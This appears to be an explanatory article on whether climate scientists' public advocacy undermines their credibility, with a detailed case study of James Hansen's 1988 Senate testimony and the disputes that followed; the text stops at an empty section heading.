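# Climate scientists' public advocacy and the question of scientific neutrality

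## What advocacy and neutrality mean for a scientist

Some climate scientists not only study climate change but also tell governments and the public what to do about it, and for decades their colleagues have disagreed over whether they should. Opponents argue that people listen to scientists because they consider them impartial, so a scientist who campaigns risks losing that trust and damaging trust in other scientists too. Supporters answer that people who understand a danger ought to press for action against it, and many of them doubt that the public objects. Whether scientists have such a duty is a moral question, but whether speaking out reduces trust in them is a factual one that psychologists and communication researchers have studied for more than a decade.

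### From reporting to protest

Four researchers who work with the same temperature records might act differently in public. The first publishes the finding that the world is warming and explains it to any journalist who calls. The second tells the journalist that greenhouse gas emissions must fall. The third writes a newspaper article in favour of a particular tax on each tonne of carbon dioxide. The fourth sits down in the road outside an oil company's offices and is arrested.

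Neutrality, for a scientist, means reporting findings without recommending what society should do about them, so a researcher who reports a warming trend must stop there to be neutral. Advocacy means using one's standing as a scientist to recommend a course of action, usually through ordinary channels such as articles, letters and testimony. Activism means direct public action for political change, such as marches, campaigns and civil disobedience. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, distinguish the two in much the same way, and add that activism is more strongly associated with partisanship and moral urgency. Usage varies, though. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics*, an article in favour of protest, treats activism as an especially direct kind of advocacy and counts petitions as activism.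 A reader who wants to know how an arrest affects a scientist's reputation therefore needs to check which acts a study covered, whichever term its title uses.

In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, the climate scientist Simon Donner summarises his 2014 essay, which treated science and advocacy as two ends of a continuum. As scientists move towards advocacy, their personal worldview tends to have more influence on what they say. Uncertainty also tends to grow, because they have to draw on further models or ways of reaching decisions, each with its own uncertainties. Their professional risk tends to rise too, because both scientific culture and the public expect scientists to be objective.

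The researcher who reports the warming trend is near the science end of the range between science and advocacy. Her colleague who says that emissions must fall is closer to advocacy, because the temperature record alone does not establish that. He also has to judge that the harm from warming outweighs the cost of preventing it. A post on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, similarly describes advocacy as a "should" that comes from combining facts with the speaker's values. The researcher who backs a carbon tax is closer still to advocacy. She needs a view on how firms and households respond to prices, who ought to pay, and why a tax is better than regulation, and her training in climate physics does not settle these questions.

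The protester is harder to place. If her placard calls only for lower emissions, she makes the same value judgement as the colleague who spoke to the journalist, which puts her near the middle, but her much greater professional risk puts her at the advocacy end. Lydia Messling makes this objection in a doctoral thesis at the University of Reading, using two invented cases. A junior meteorologist asks for climate action of some kind, and senior professors have her supervisor tell her to quieten down. A volcanologist argues for a detailed carbon tax, well outside his expertise, and his university praises his outreach. Worldview and risk run in opposite directions in these cases, so a single line cannot represent both. Messling's own scheme separates "action advocacy", which asks for something to happen, from advocacy of a specific policy. The objection assumes more than Donner claims for his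 continuum, which he calls approximate and offers as an aid to scientists choosing a position. In his view the only wrong position is one that others assign or that a scientist adopts without reflection.

The continuum still yields a testable prediction. According to *Scientists as communicators* (2014), a conference abstract, the more value judgement a statement contains, the more it should put a scientist's credibility at risk. *Risk, Advocacy, and Values in Engagement (RAVE)* (Schmidt and Donner, 2017) instead ties the risk to whether the audience shares the values behind the advocacy. On that account, a strongly worded call for a popular policy might not harm a scientist's credibility at all, while a mild call for an unpopular policy could harm it considerably.

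### Pielke's four roles

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorted scientists by what they do for the people who make decisions. His 2007 book, *The Honest Broker*, describes four roles:

- A pure scientist publishes research and takes no part in how anyone uses it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers or the public ask, and goes no further than the facts.
- An issue advocate argues for a particular choice.
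- An honest broker sets out the range of available choices and leaves the decision to others.

The researcher who reports the warming trend is a pure scientist when she publishes it and a science arbiter when she answers the journalist. The supporter of the tax is an issue advocate. The colleague who says that emissions must fall is also an issue advocate, though less clearly, because he rules out only carrying on as before. None of them is an honest broker. An honest broker would compare a tax, a subsidy, a regulation and spending on flood defences, and explain the likely consequences of each. Pielke thinks scientists take this role too seldom. He also describes a "stealth advocate", who, in Messling's summary, covertly narrows the options while appearing to do something else.

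Pielke's honest broker shows how his scheme differs from Donner's. She has to go well beyond climate physics and so takes on a good deal of uncertainty, which moves her along Donner's continuum, but she recommends nothing. In practice, a single word often identifies an advocate. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) had to write the same text once as an arbiter and once as an advocate for *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*. They found little concrete guidance on how to sound like an advocate, though several experts agreed that a key sign is stating what people "should" do.

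### Where the expectation of neutrality comes from

In 1942 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a set of norms he thought governed science as an institution. One of them was disinterestedness, which meant that scientists should not let what they stand to gain from a claim affect whether they make or accept it. He thought the institution kept scientists' motives in check because rivals can examine a result and expose anyone who has distorted it for money, fame or a cause. He did not suppose that scientists were more honest than other people.

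Read strictly, the norm of neutrality allows a scientist to write a newspaper article about a tax but not to adjust the temperature record to support the tax. Opponents of advocacy extend the norm from findings to public conduct because most citizens cannot check a temperature record, and may instead judge it by whether the scientist seems to want a particular answer.

A scientist can accept that science is not free of values and still be neutral in public, for example by declining to tell a parliament how to vote. Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) report in *Advocacy* that many philosophers of science consider value-free science neither possible nor desirable, since values help to determine what counts as good research. Scientists study cancer, for instance, because people want to cure it.

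The best-known written statement of neutrality is in the rules of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and its reports underlie the international climate negotiations. The IPCC (2024) calls its assessments "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Under its governing principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy" but may deal objectively with factors relevant to applying particular policies. The book chapter *Policy relevance and neutrality* quotes a stronger description from 2013, in which the panel called its work "never policy-prescriptive".

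The rule leaves room for conditional statements. An IPCC report can state that emissions must fall steeply if governments want to hold warming to 2°C, but it cannot tell governments to adopt that goal. The same distinction applies to the colleague who spoke to the journalist. His sentence is close to a finding if it includes the condition, but without it he has supplied the goal himself. Keeping to this boundary still takes work. Donner cites the panel's admission that deciding when human influence on the climate becomes "dangerous", a word from the UN climate treaty, involves value judgements as well as risk assessment. He also reports that the panel's members can spend hours or days considering how readers will interpret individual words. The principle as worded covers reports, and does not settle what a scientist who helped to write one may recommend under her own name.

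### The claim as a chain

Credibility is how competent, honest and well-intentioned an audience judges a particular scientist to be. Trust in the field is how far the public relies on a whole group, such as climate scientists. One can change without the other, since a newspaper reader may decide that one professor is a zealot and still believe the rest. Researchers call it spillover when one scientist's conduct does change trust in the others. The climate scientists whom Messling and colleagues interviewed worried about their standing with their peers as well as with the public, and some thought losing their colleagues' trust was the more serious danger, because colleagues judge whether research is sound. Most of the experiments measure only what the public thinks.

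Opponents of advocacy fear that it harms policy through a series of steps. When a scientist advocates a policy, the audience infers a motive, and that inference lowers her credibility. The loss spreads to trust in the field, which then has less influence on policy. This harm requires every step to hold, but each step might also work in reverse. For example, an audience might take a plea for a tax as evidence that the scientist cares about other people. Silence may also damage credibility. The 2024 article *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* warns that confusing scientific and advocacy roles could undermine trust in science, but adds that the risk to credibility might be as high if scientists stayed out of advocacy when they judged a threat to be extreme.

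Researchers can test the links separately. To study the inferred motive, they can show people a scientist's statement and ask why the scientist made it. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, asked about six possible motives, including serving the public, persuading people to act, gaining personal promotion and promoting political views. They expected people to find scientists more credible if they seemed to want to serve the public, and less credible if they seemed to be promoting political views. They made no prediction about the wish to persuade, although much of the case against advocacy assumes that people resent persuasion.

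The link from motive to credibility is easy to misread, because people who already dislike a scientist may suspect worse motives for that reason, in which case low credibility causes the suspicion. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing what people believe about motives before they read anything. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney did this by leading some readers to think that climate scientists mostly want to inform and others to think that they mostly want to persuade. Spillover is simpler to test, by asking people about the whole field after they have read about one member of it. The final link is the hardest to test, because questionnaires can measure whether readers support a policy but not what a legislature would have done if a scientist had kept quiet. That evidence has to come from history.

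### Vignette experiments and effect sizes

Most tests of the earlier links are vignette experiments, in which people are randomly assigned to read different short descriptions of a person or event and then answer the same questions. Beall and colleagues gave 2,453 American adults a short newspaper piece by an invented expert, Dr Wilson. Among the versions about influenza, one described only the dangers of the disease. Another added a proposal for a law requiring signs about hand washing in restaurants and public buildings, and a third instead proposed a law requiring all Americans to have a flu shot every year. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been alike in age, politics and prior trust apart from chance variation, and any larger difference in their ratings of Dr Wilson came from the proposal. In some experiments, including those of Thürmer and colleagues, each person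 reads about and rates two scientists, which gives a more precise comparison but may make the contrast between them more obvious.

The method gives researchers more control but is less realistic. The fictional Dr Wilson has no past, opponents or television appearances, and readers rate him minutes after first reading about him. A vignette experiment can show how a statement affects a first impression, but it is much weaker evidence of how ten years of such statements affect a famous scientist's reputation.

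Researchers report the size of a difference as an effect size, often written *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. On the eight-point credibility scale of Beall and colleagues, the standard deviation was 1.42, so a *d* of 0.2 would mean a gap of a little over a quarter of a point. By a convention from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If ratings follow the usual bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a person picked at random from the higher group would give a higher rating than one picked from the other group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. A *d* of 0.5 would make it about 64. Effect size differs from statistical significance, which concerns whether chance alone could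 easily have produced the gap, and with enough participants even a trivial difference becomes significant.

Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. In a hypothetical example, an article lowers its author's credibility by 0.2 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of lost credibility lowers trust in the field by 0.3. The article then lowers trust in the field by 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small for most experiments to detect. Small losses could add up for someone who reads hundreds of such articles, or they could fade within a week. An experiment in which people read one article and respond immediately cannot show which happens.

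## James Hansen's 1988 testimony and the dispute it started

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, a climatologist and director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. The claim made front pages the next day. Many of his colleagues thought he had expressed more certainty than the evidence allowed, and were still saying so a year later. Hansen went on to campaign for cuts in emissions, and police began arresting him at protests when he was in his late sixties. His career gives a record of decades, much longer than an experiment lasting minutes, but the effects of his conduct are hard to separate from those of the weather, the press and national politics.

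### What Hansen told the senators

Hansen (1988) opened his testimony, published in the hearing record *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, with three conclusions. The Earth was warmer in 1988 than at any time since instrumental measurements began. The warming was large enough for him to ascribe it to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence". His group's computer simulations indicated that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to start changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heatwaves.

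Hansen gave numbers for his third conclusion, that the greenhouse effect was already large enough to begin changing the odds of extreme events such as summer heat waves. He called a summer "hot" if it matched the hottest third of summers between 1950 and 1980, so the chance of a hot summer in those years was 33 percent. For Washington, the chance in his model simulations rose to 55 to 70 percent by the 1990s, and he estimated 40 to 60 percent for the late 1980s. On television three days later, he illustrated the change with two large dice. One had two red sides, representing the chance of a hot summer in the earlier period, and the other had four, representing the chance by the end of the century.

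Much of the United States was in drought that June, and Hansen told the senators that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". He claimed that the greenhouse effect made such droughts more likely in the Southeast and Midwest. The Associated Press (2018), republishing its report from the time, reported this correctly in its first sentence. It also quoted another witness, the climate modeller Syukuro Manabe, who thought natural fluctuations were a more likely cause of the drought than greenhouse warming. Hansen (2021) recalls in *1988*, a draft chapter of his memoirs, that most stories, including the television news, wrongly reported that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect.

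Hansen had helped cause the confusion. He had given the senators a physical explanation for dry Midwestern summers, in which the Atlantic off the east coast warms more slowly than the land, high pressure builds along the coast, and warm air flows north into the interior. He described this as only a tendency in his model, which he called "an imperfect tool". Jerome Namias, whom Hansen describes as the country's most respected weather forecaster, saw him on television and thought he was explaining the drought. Hansen now considers this part of his testimony a mistake, because the model's grid spacing, about 1,000 kilometres, was too coarse to give reliable results for one region. In later models with a more realistic ocean, the water off the east coast warmed more than average, which contradicts the first step of his explanation.

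Hansen said his most famous line to reporters just after the hearing, according to VPM's excerpt from Mark Bowen's *Censoring Science* (2008). He told them it was time "to stop waffling" and say that the greenhouse effect was here. He had written the line down for the hearing but forgotten to use it. In his own version, he said "the evidence is pretty strong" that the effect was here, a qualification missing from Bowen's quotation.

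Hansen did not recommend a policy in his statement. He asked only for better climate models and more observations. Another witness, George Woodwell, testified at the same hearing that a cut of about three billion tons in annual carbon emissions was "well within reach", which is advocacy in the ordinary sense. Hansen was closer to Pielke's science arbiter. The dispute that followed was therefore mainly about how certain a scientist may sound in public, and it is weak evidence about what happens to scientists who back a tax or a treaty.

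### The 99 percent claim

Global temperature varies from year to year even without outside influences on the climate, because the air and ocean move heat around. To say that a warming is real, a scientist has to show that it is too large to be one of these fluctuations. Hansen told the senators that by 1987 the Earth was almost 0.4°C warmer than its 1950–1980 average, and that 1988 was running above 0.4°C. He did not tell them how large the natural fluctuations were, but his memoir gives the figure he used, a standard deviation of 0.13°C, which is how far annual temperatures typically differed from their 30-year average.

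The warming of 0.4°C was about three times the standard deviation of 0.13°C. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, a departure that large in either direction occurs by chance about once in 500 times. A 1 percent chance corresponds to a departure of only about 2.6 standard deviations, or 0.34°C. Hansen was therefore rounding his own result cautiously when he put the chance at "about 1 percent", and from that figure he concluded with 99 percent confidence that the warming was a real trend.

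The 99 percent covered only that first step. For the cause, he relied on the match between the size of the warming and what his model predicted from greenhouse gases, and on details such as a cooling stratosphere and stronger warming in winter and at high latitudes. He said the signal in these details was "at best just beginning to emerge", and he presented his conclusion about the cause as his opinion. Accounts of the testimony rarely kept this distinction. The Associated Press reported that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame man-made gases, and even sympathetic scientists have since applied the 99 percent to the cause.

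The disputed assumption was that 0.13°C captured everything nature could do. That number describes how single years scatter around an average. A warming that lasts for decades might instead come from a slow natural swing, or from a change in the Sun, and year-to-year scatter says little about either. The answer is sensitive to the figure, as a recalculation with larger values shows:

| Assumed natural variation (standard deviation) | Size of a 0.4°C warming in standard deviations | Chance of a departure that large |
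|---|---|---|
| 0.13°C (Hansen's figure) | 3.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.16°C | 2.5 | 1.2% |
| 0.20°C | 2.0 | 4.6% |
| 0.25°C | 1.6 | 11% |

There was some reason to suspect slow swings in the climate. At a Senate hearing in 1987, a senator had asked whether the Sun might explain why the globe cooled between 1940 and 1970, while people were burning increasing amounts of fossil fuel. NASA's deputy administrator replied that scientists did not fully understand what drives the climate. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, the climatologist Stephen Schneider said it would take another decade, or possibly two, to be sure that the greenhouse signal had appeared. He cited faulty or missing temperature readings and poor data on competing causes such as the Sun's output and dust. Hansen thought those causes were small. Satellites had shown little change in sunlight, and two large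 volcanic eruptions had cooled the Earth for only a few years. But the satellite measurements had begun only in the late 1970s, so they could not show what the Sun had done before then.

Andrew Solow, a statistician at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, accepted that the world had warmed over the century but doubted that greenhouse gases were responsible. He removed the long-term trend from the temperature record before looking for a human influence. This makes sense if the trend began for natural reasons, because the question is then whether recent warming exceeds it. But if greenhouse gases caused part of the trend, removing it discards some of the evidence. Hansen called the step arbitrary. Both men were making an assumption about the point in dispute, and the data available in 1989 could not show which of them was right.

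Schneider shared Hansen's alarm about future warming. He thought the strongest argument for concern was the well-understood physics of heat-trapping gases, which did not depend on a few tenths of a degree in the historical record. In his view, a scientist could urge the government to act without claiming that greenhouse warming was already detectable.

### Why the 1986 and 1987 testimonies failed

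Hansen had told senators much the same thing twice before. Besel (2013), in *Accommodating Climate Change Science*, compared the three testimonies to find out why only the last one caught on. In June 1986, Hansen began with his methods. Senator John Chafee had to ask him to slow down, and then asked what the green on a map meant. Hansen warned that the geographic details of his predictions could not be trusted and that "a number of qualifications and caveats" must accompany the results. When Chafee asked what he would do if he were king, Hansen answered that he would like to understand the problem better before ordering any dramatic actions.

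Hansen also put method ahead of findings in his November 1987 testimony, and he called his view of the most likely future a guess. Other witnesses expressed doubt, including the deputy secretary of commerce, who said that nobody had confirmed any direct climate change due to carbon dioxide. The New York Times published nothing about Hansen's testimony in 1986 or 1987, and the Washington Post ran only one article, in 1986.

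In his 1988 testimony, Hansen gave his conclusions first, tied his charts to the heat people were living through, and cut back on hedging. Besel counts only one sentence in the speech about what remained unclear, but in the transcript Hansen also says that scientists needed more data, that other factors were affecting the climate, and that droughts might become more common "if our model is approximately correct". He put these caveats after the findings, where reporters were less likely to quote them.

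After the 1987 hearing, held on a rainy day, Hansen suggested holding the next one in summer. Senator Timothy Wirth, who ran the 1988 hearing, moved Hansen to the front of the witness list in case the television crews left early. According to Grist (2008), an aide to Wirth recalled that they had agreed to work out when Washington would be really hot.

According to one story, Wirth's staff opened the hearing room windows the night before so that the air conditioning would fail and the witnesses would sweat. Lipsky, in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*, traces it to Wirth himself, who told the television programme Frontline in 2007 that "we" had done it. Newsweek repeated it a few months later. By 2015 sceptics were citing the story as proof that politicians had manipulated the public, and Wirth then told the Washington Post that it was untrue. Lipsky believes the first version and blames the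 retraction on the political climate after the leaked emails of 2009. He may be right, but the story remains unproven because its only known source has withdrawn it. In Wirth's original account, Hansen had no part in the plan.

There is better evidence that the hearing was deliberately timed for hot weather. The Post reported that a bill's timetable had fixed the day and that the heat was a coincidence. Schneider, however, had written in a 1989 book that Wirth chose 23 June months ahead because it was the anniversary of Washington's hottest day on record. The recollections of the aide and Hansen also suggest that summer was chosen deliberately, whatever determined the exact day.

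### The colleagues' objections

Misreporting of the drought caused the first wave of anger. According to Schneider, many atmospheric scientists had not seen what Hansen told the Senate and accepted the version in the news. In September 1988 researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research announced calculations suggesting that unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific had pushed storms away from the United States. News outlets then reported that the greenhouse effect had not caused the drought, though Hansen had never claimed that it had.

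Two further objections concerned the temperature record. In January 1989 the New York Times reported a study that found no warming trend in the 48 contiguous states since 1895. Critics also argued that cities had grown up around many thermometers and warmed them. Hansen raised both objections with Tom Karl, a government specialist in temperature data who had helped write the 48-state study. Together they found that the United States had warmed by 0.26°C per century between 1900 and 1987, about half the global rate. The 48 states cover only about 1.5 percent of the globe, so their slower trend was not surprising. Schneider reported that the effect of cities had led Hansen's group to overestimate American warming by about 0.3°C. Even if the global record were wrong by that much, which he considered a very conservative assumption, the group's estimate of warming over the past century would fall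 only from 0.8°C to 0.5°C.

In May 1989 Richard Kerr, a reporter for Science, attended a climate workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, that centred on Hansen's testimony. His article was titled "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". In his memoir, Hansen concedes that Kerr reported unanimous criticism, but then quotes the passages that help his own case, so the critics may seem milder there than they did in Science. One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say that greenhouse warming was "probably there". Another was bothered that a scientist was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". Kerr wrote that the critics did not think Hansen demonstrably wrong, but objected that he left out the qualifiers that such an imprecise science required.

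Hansen reads these remarks as a sign that his colleagues privately agreed with him but lacked the nerve to say so, and he later based an argument about scientific reticence on experiences like this one. The secret ballot does not quite support this reading, because a scientist who thought the chance was 70 percent would have voted yes and could still have objected to a colleague who sounded 99 percent sure. The second remark is stronger evidence for it, because it concerns what scientists were willing to say rather than what they believed.

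Hansen replied to the charge of poor hedging by arguing that his critics had focused on climate models, whereas his claim that the world was warming came from observations and his claim about the cause came from knowing how much heat greenhouse gases trap compared with natural influences. He also told Kerr that "when we're at this level of signal to noise, anyone can disagree with me". That is a large concession from someone who had claimed 99 percent confidence, and it fits better with his claim about the cause, to which he had attached no number. In a footnote in the memoir, he adds that he meant both expressions of confidence as a lay person would understand them, but lay readers were the people most likely to treat them as one.

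The geochemist Wallace Broecker called Hansen from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences, where Namias was denouncing the testimony, and offered to read out a clarification. Hansen refused, partly because he disagreed with Namias, who held that the drought had no connection with the greenhouse effect. He also feared that admitting even a minor flaw would reach the news and "spoil any good produced by the testimony". Opponents of advocacy worry about this second kind of reasoning, in which a scientist weighs a correction by its likely effect on the public. Hansen nonetheless kept his standing among scientists, and the Academy elected him a member in 1996.

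### What the testimony changed

Supporters credit the hearing with a sharp rise in public awareness. Grist reports that 68 percent of Americans surveyed in the following months had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981. The historian Spencer Weart, whose figures Besel uses, gives 79 percent for a 1989 poll. Grist also reports that members of Congress had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of 1988.

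These comparisons start seven years before the hearing, so they also reflect other events in that period. Time magazine put global warming on its cover in October 1987. That year governments also agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases that destroy the ozone layer, and in June 1988 two UN agencies published a major report on warming. Above all, that summer Yellowstone National Park burned, the Mississippi ran too low for barges and Bangladesh flooded. Schneider thought this combination of events had pushed global warming into public view. The count of bills has a similar weakness, since it covers the whole year and Congress was already working on climate legislation before Hansen spoke. None of the 32 bills became law.

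Hansen gave a similar message at hearings in 1986 and 1987, and the press barely noticed. The comparison with 1988 is rough, because the weather, the order of witnesses and his way of speaking had all changed, and their effects can't be separated. Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee, who tracked American news coverage of environmental issues, concluded in 1993 that the timing of the testimony was critical and had set off a surge of coverage. Their account of the press is credible, but it leaves open how many people would have heard about the greenhouse effect that summer from stories about the drought alone.

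### From witness to protester

Hansen's next major appearance brought him into open conflict with the government he worked for. Before a Senate hearing on 8 May 1989, the White House Office of Management and Budget, which reviews what federal officials tell Congress, ordered three changes to his written testimony. One added a paragraph saying that his results were "not … reliable predictions". Another said that scientists did not know how much human activity, as opposed to natural processes, contributed to changes in the gases and other factors that drive climate. The third altered his statement that many options for slowing the growth of carbon dioxide made economic and environmental sense even without the greenhouse effect. The office's version said that any such option *should* make economic and environmental sense without it, which implied that the greenhouse effect alone could not justify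 one.

Before a 1989 Senate hearing, the White House edited Hansen's testimony in ways that would have put the government's opinions into a statement that carried his name. Hansen faxed the edits to Senator Al Gore, who chaired the hearing, and suggested that Gore ask him about the first one in public. The New York Times ran the story on its front page on the morning of the hearing. According to the hearing record, *Climate Surprises* (Hansen, 1989), he told the senators that his opinions were scientific conclusions and not necessarily NASA policy. By the next day the White House had admitted the changes.

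The dispute overshadowed the science. Hansen had come to explain that warming would intensify both droughts and heavy rain, a point he felt he had neglected in 1988. Instead he held up a one-watt Christmas tree bulb to show how much extra heat greenhouse gases were adding to each square metre of the Earth. In *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, a later draft about the episode, Hansen (2024) admits that people probably wondered why anyone would fuss over so small a bulb.

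Hansen's disclosure that his testimony had been censored may have moved policy more than the 1988 hearing did. Within a week, newspapers reported that President George H. W. Bush would call a meeting on global warming and that the United States now wanted a treaty. Bush signed the UN climate convention in 1992. Hansen gives Gore much of the credit for this shift, because Gore used the censorship story to press a president whose chief of staff opposed a treaty. The writer Nathaniel Rich instead credits discussions inside the administration, and preparations for the 1992 summit had begun before Bush took office. If Hansen is right, the pressure came from a scientist exposing interference with his evidence, which differs from recommending a policy and probably attracts more public sympathy.

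Press coverage of the greenhouse effect had meanwhile turned hostile. In a newspaper column that September, Meadows (1989) collected headlines such as "High Cost of Greenhouse Hysteria" and observed that the issue was sure to be politicised once it became popular. Hansen had already decided to return to research and leave the interviews to Schneider and others.

Hansen returned to public argument in the 2000s. In January 2006 the New York Times reported his complaint that, after he called for prompt cuts in emissions in a lecture, NASA officials had ordered staff to review his lectures, papers and requests from journalists. NASA denied trying to silence him, and in March it issued a policy that let its scientists give personal views if they labelled them as personal. The Scientist's *James Hansen speaks...and maybe says too much* describes a conference talk from this period. He began by saying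 that he was not speaking for NASA or the government, then presented many figures and warned that warming was close to "a point of no return".

Hansen later became an activist. Police arrested him in West Virginia in 2009 at a protest against mountaintop coal mining, and outside the White House in 2010, 2011 and 2013 at demonstrations against the same kind of mining and the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He retired from NASA in April 2013, saying that he wanted to be free to campaign and to support lawsuits against governments. Experimenters have since tested how an arrest affects a scientist's credibility. Researchers can't judge this effect from Hansen's own career, because by 2009 most Americans who knew his name had already formed a view of him.

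### How the claims have held up

Later evidence supported the detection claim. In 1995, seven years after Hansen's testimony and a little sooner than Schneider had expected, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. It had far more data and many more contributors than Hansen had. RealClimate (2018) tested the claim by using a newer model to simulate the range of temperatures that natural causes alone would have produced. Actual temperatures had risen above that range by about 1978. Even with the model's estimate of random variation doubled, every year after 1985 was more than three standard deviations too warm for natural causes alone. The newer model came from Hansen's own institute, so the test is not independent, but it addresses the right objection by including the natural influences that Hansen's 0.13°C left out. The post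 also describes him as "going out on a little bit of a limb" in 1988. He turned out to be right, but that does not show that the evidence he had then justified 99 percent confidence.

His projections are a separate matter. They came from three scenarios for the growth of greenhouse gases and other trace gases. Scenario A assumed fast growth, B was intermediate, and C assumed drastic cuts that ended growth by 2000. RealClimate compared the warming in each with measurements from 1984 to 2017:

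| | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.33°C |
| Scenario B | 0.28°C |
| Scenario C | 0.16°C |
| Observed, in two records | 0.19°C and 0.21°C |

The world warmed at a rate between those of Scenarios B and C, and noticeably more slowly than B. A climate projection combines an assumption about future greenhouse gases with a calculation of how the climate responds to them. Scenario B overstated the total heating influence by 20 to 30 percent, mostly because Hansen's group designed it in 1983, before the Montreal Protocol restrained the chlorofluorocarbons that both trap heat and destroy ozone. Reducing B's warming by the same 20 to 30 percent gives 0.20 to 0.22°C per decade, very close to the observed rate. The model was still slightly too sensitive. It warmed by 4.2°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, and the post estimates that about 3.6°C would have matched better. All three scenarios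 were more accurate than a forecast that temperatures would stay at their average for the previous 20 years.

Patrick Michaels, a University of Virginia climatologist who had attacked Hansen in the Washington Post in 1989, later testified to Congress that Hansen's predictions had been wrong by 300 percent. RealClimate points out that Michaels's graph showed only Scenario A, with the other two scenarios removed. Hansen had made it needlessly easy to treat A as his prediction. He had told senators in 1987 that B was the most plausible scenario, but in his spoken testimony in 1988 he described A as "business as usual" and did not repeat that B was more plausible.

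## The case for keeping scientists out of policy arguments

Hansen's critics in 1989 complained mainly about how certain he sounded. Some scientists object to policy advocacy itself, even by colleagues who hedge every finding correctly. They think scientists should explain what is happening to the climate and leave the choice of policy to others. Tamsin Edwards, a climate modeller then at the University of Bristol, defended this view in the Guardian on 31 July 2013, under the headline "Climate scientists must not advocate particular policies". Her closing lines, quoted in a critical post by CSAG, a climate research group at the University of Cape Town, included "I care more about restoring trust in science than about calling people to action".

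In *Written evidence submitted by Dr Tamsin Edwards*, a 2016 submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Edwards asked more scientists to appear in the media and online. She argued that the public mostly hears about climate science through third parties, which makes people more likely to suspect hidden agendas. Robert Lackey, a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, took a similar position in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy* (Lackey, 2007). He wrote that scientists have an obligation to explain their work to decision-makers, especially if the public pays for it, and that publishing in journals is not enough. He also thinks they should correct people who misuse science to support a policy, and he objects only when scientists promote a policy of their own.

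People who want scientists to stay out of policy arguments give four main reasons, often together. Recommending a policy may reduce public trust in scientists, bias their research, give their values undue weight in a democratic decision, and lower their standing among colleagues. Each could be true without the others. For example, the public might welcome scientists' policy recommendations even if commitment to those policies had biased the research.

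### Trust and influence

Grist's *Conservative hostility to science predates climate science* quotes Edwards's core claim that "advocacy by climate scientists has damaged trust in the science". This strategic argument should appeal even to people who want strong climate policy. If the people who run a climate model also campaign for a carbon tax, anyone who dislikes the tax has a reason to doubt the model. The campaign might then win some support for the tax but weaken the public's belief that warming is a problem.

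In an interview with the journalist Roger Harrabin (*Tamsin Edwards*, Open University, 2015), Tamsin Edwards said she thought combative argument entrenches people. She thought they need room to change their minds in stages, from doubting the warming to accepting it and then to disagreeing only about what to do. Sceptics will probably find this easier if accepting the science does not seem to mean accepting a scientist's preferred policy.

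Lackey also worries about scientific institutions. Some scientific societies declare that biological diversity is good in itself, and he asks whether their journals should then publish only papers that share this preference, and whether outsiders can still regard the journals as neutral on policy.

Grist's writer replied that Edwards had offered no evidence of any damage, and he doubted that it made much difference whether climate scientists backed particular policies. Vignette experiments can test the strategic argument's claims about credibility, but not its claims about influence on legislators.

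### Bias in the research

Ulf Büntgen, a geography professor at Cambridge, was more concerned about the research itself. In 2024 he published *The importance of distinguishing climate science from climate activism* in the journal npj Climate Action. According to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, he argued that scholars should have no vested interest in the outcome of their studies. He also worried that activists who "pretend to be scientists" could harm the credibility of the whole field.

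This argument concerns how people come to know things, and it does not require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose a scientist has told audiences for years that warming is making a certain kind of storm more frequent. She then receives two analyses of the storm records, and only one shows an increase. She looks hard for faults in the other and finds some, because old records always have faults. She checks the welcome analysis less carefully and publishes it. She could defend each decision on its own, but together they favour the result she had already announced. Public commitment makes this more likely because, if she changed her mind, she would have to retract her claim in front of her supporters. It can also affect which questions she chooses to study.

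One climate scientist interviewed by Messling and colleagues thought an advocate can still do valid science but has "lost something in terms of the objectivity". Others thought scientists might bias their work by leaving out uncertainty or dissenting views to prompt action. Such omissions affect what the public hears, even if the published paper is sound.

Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, replied that activism does not inherently lead to biased science. *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025) added that Büntgen had not defined "science" or "activism". Money and ambition can also bias research, and reviewers may find it easier to account for a commitment that a scientist has declared publicly.

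These replies do not rule out that advocacy sometimes biases research. Surveys cannot show how often this happens, because neither the public nor the scientists themselves can reliably detect the bias. Researchers would have to compare advocates' results with those of colleagues who studied the same question, or with later measurements. Hansen's 1988 projections do not provide such a test, because his group designed the scenarios long before he became a campaigner.

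### Who chooses the goals

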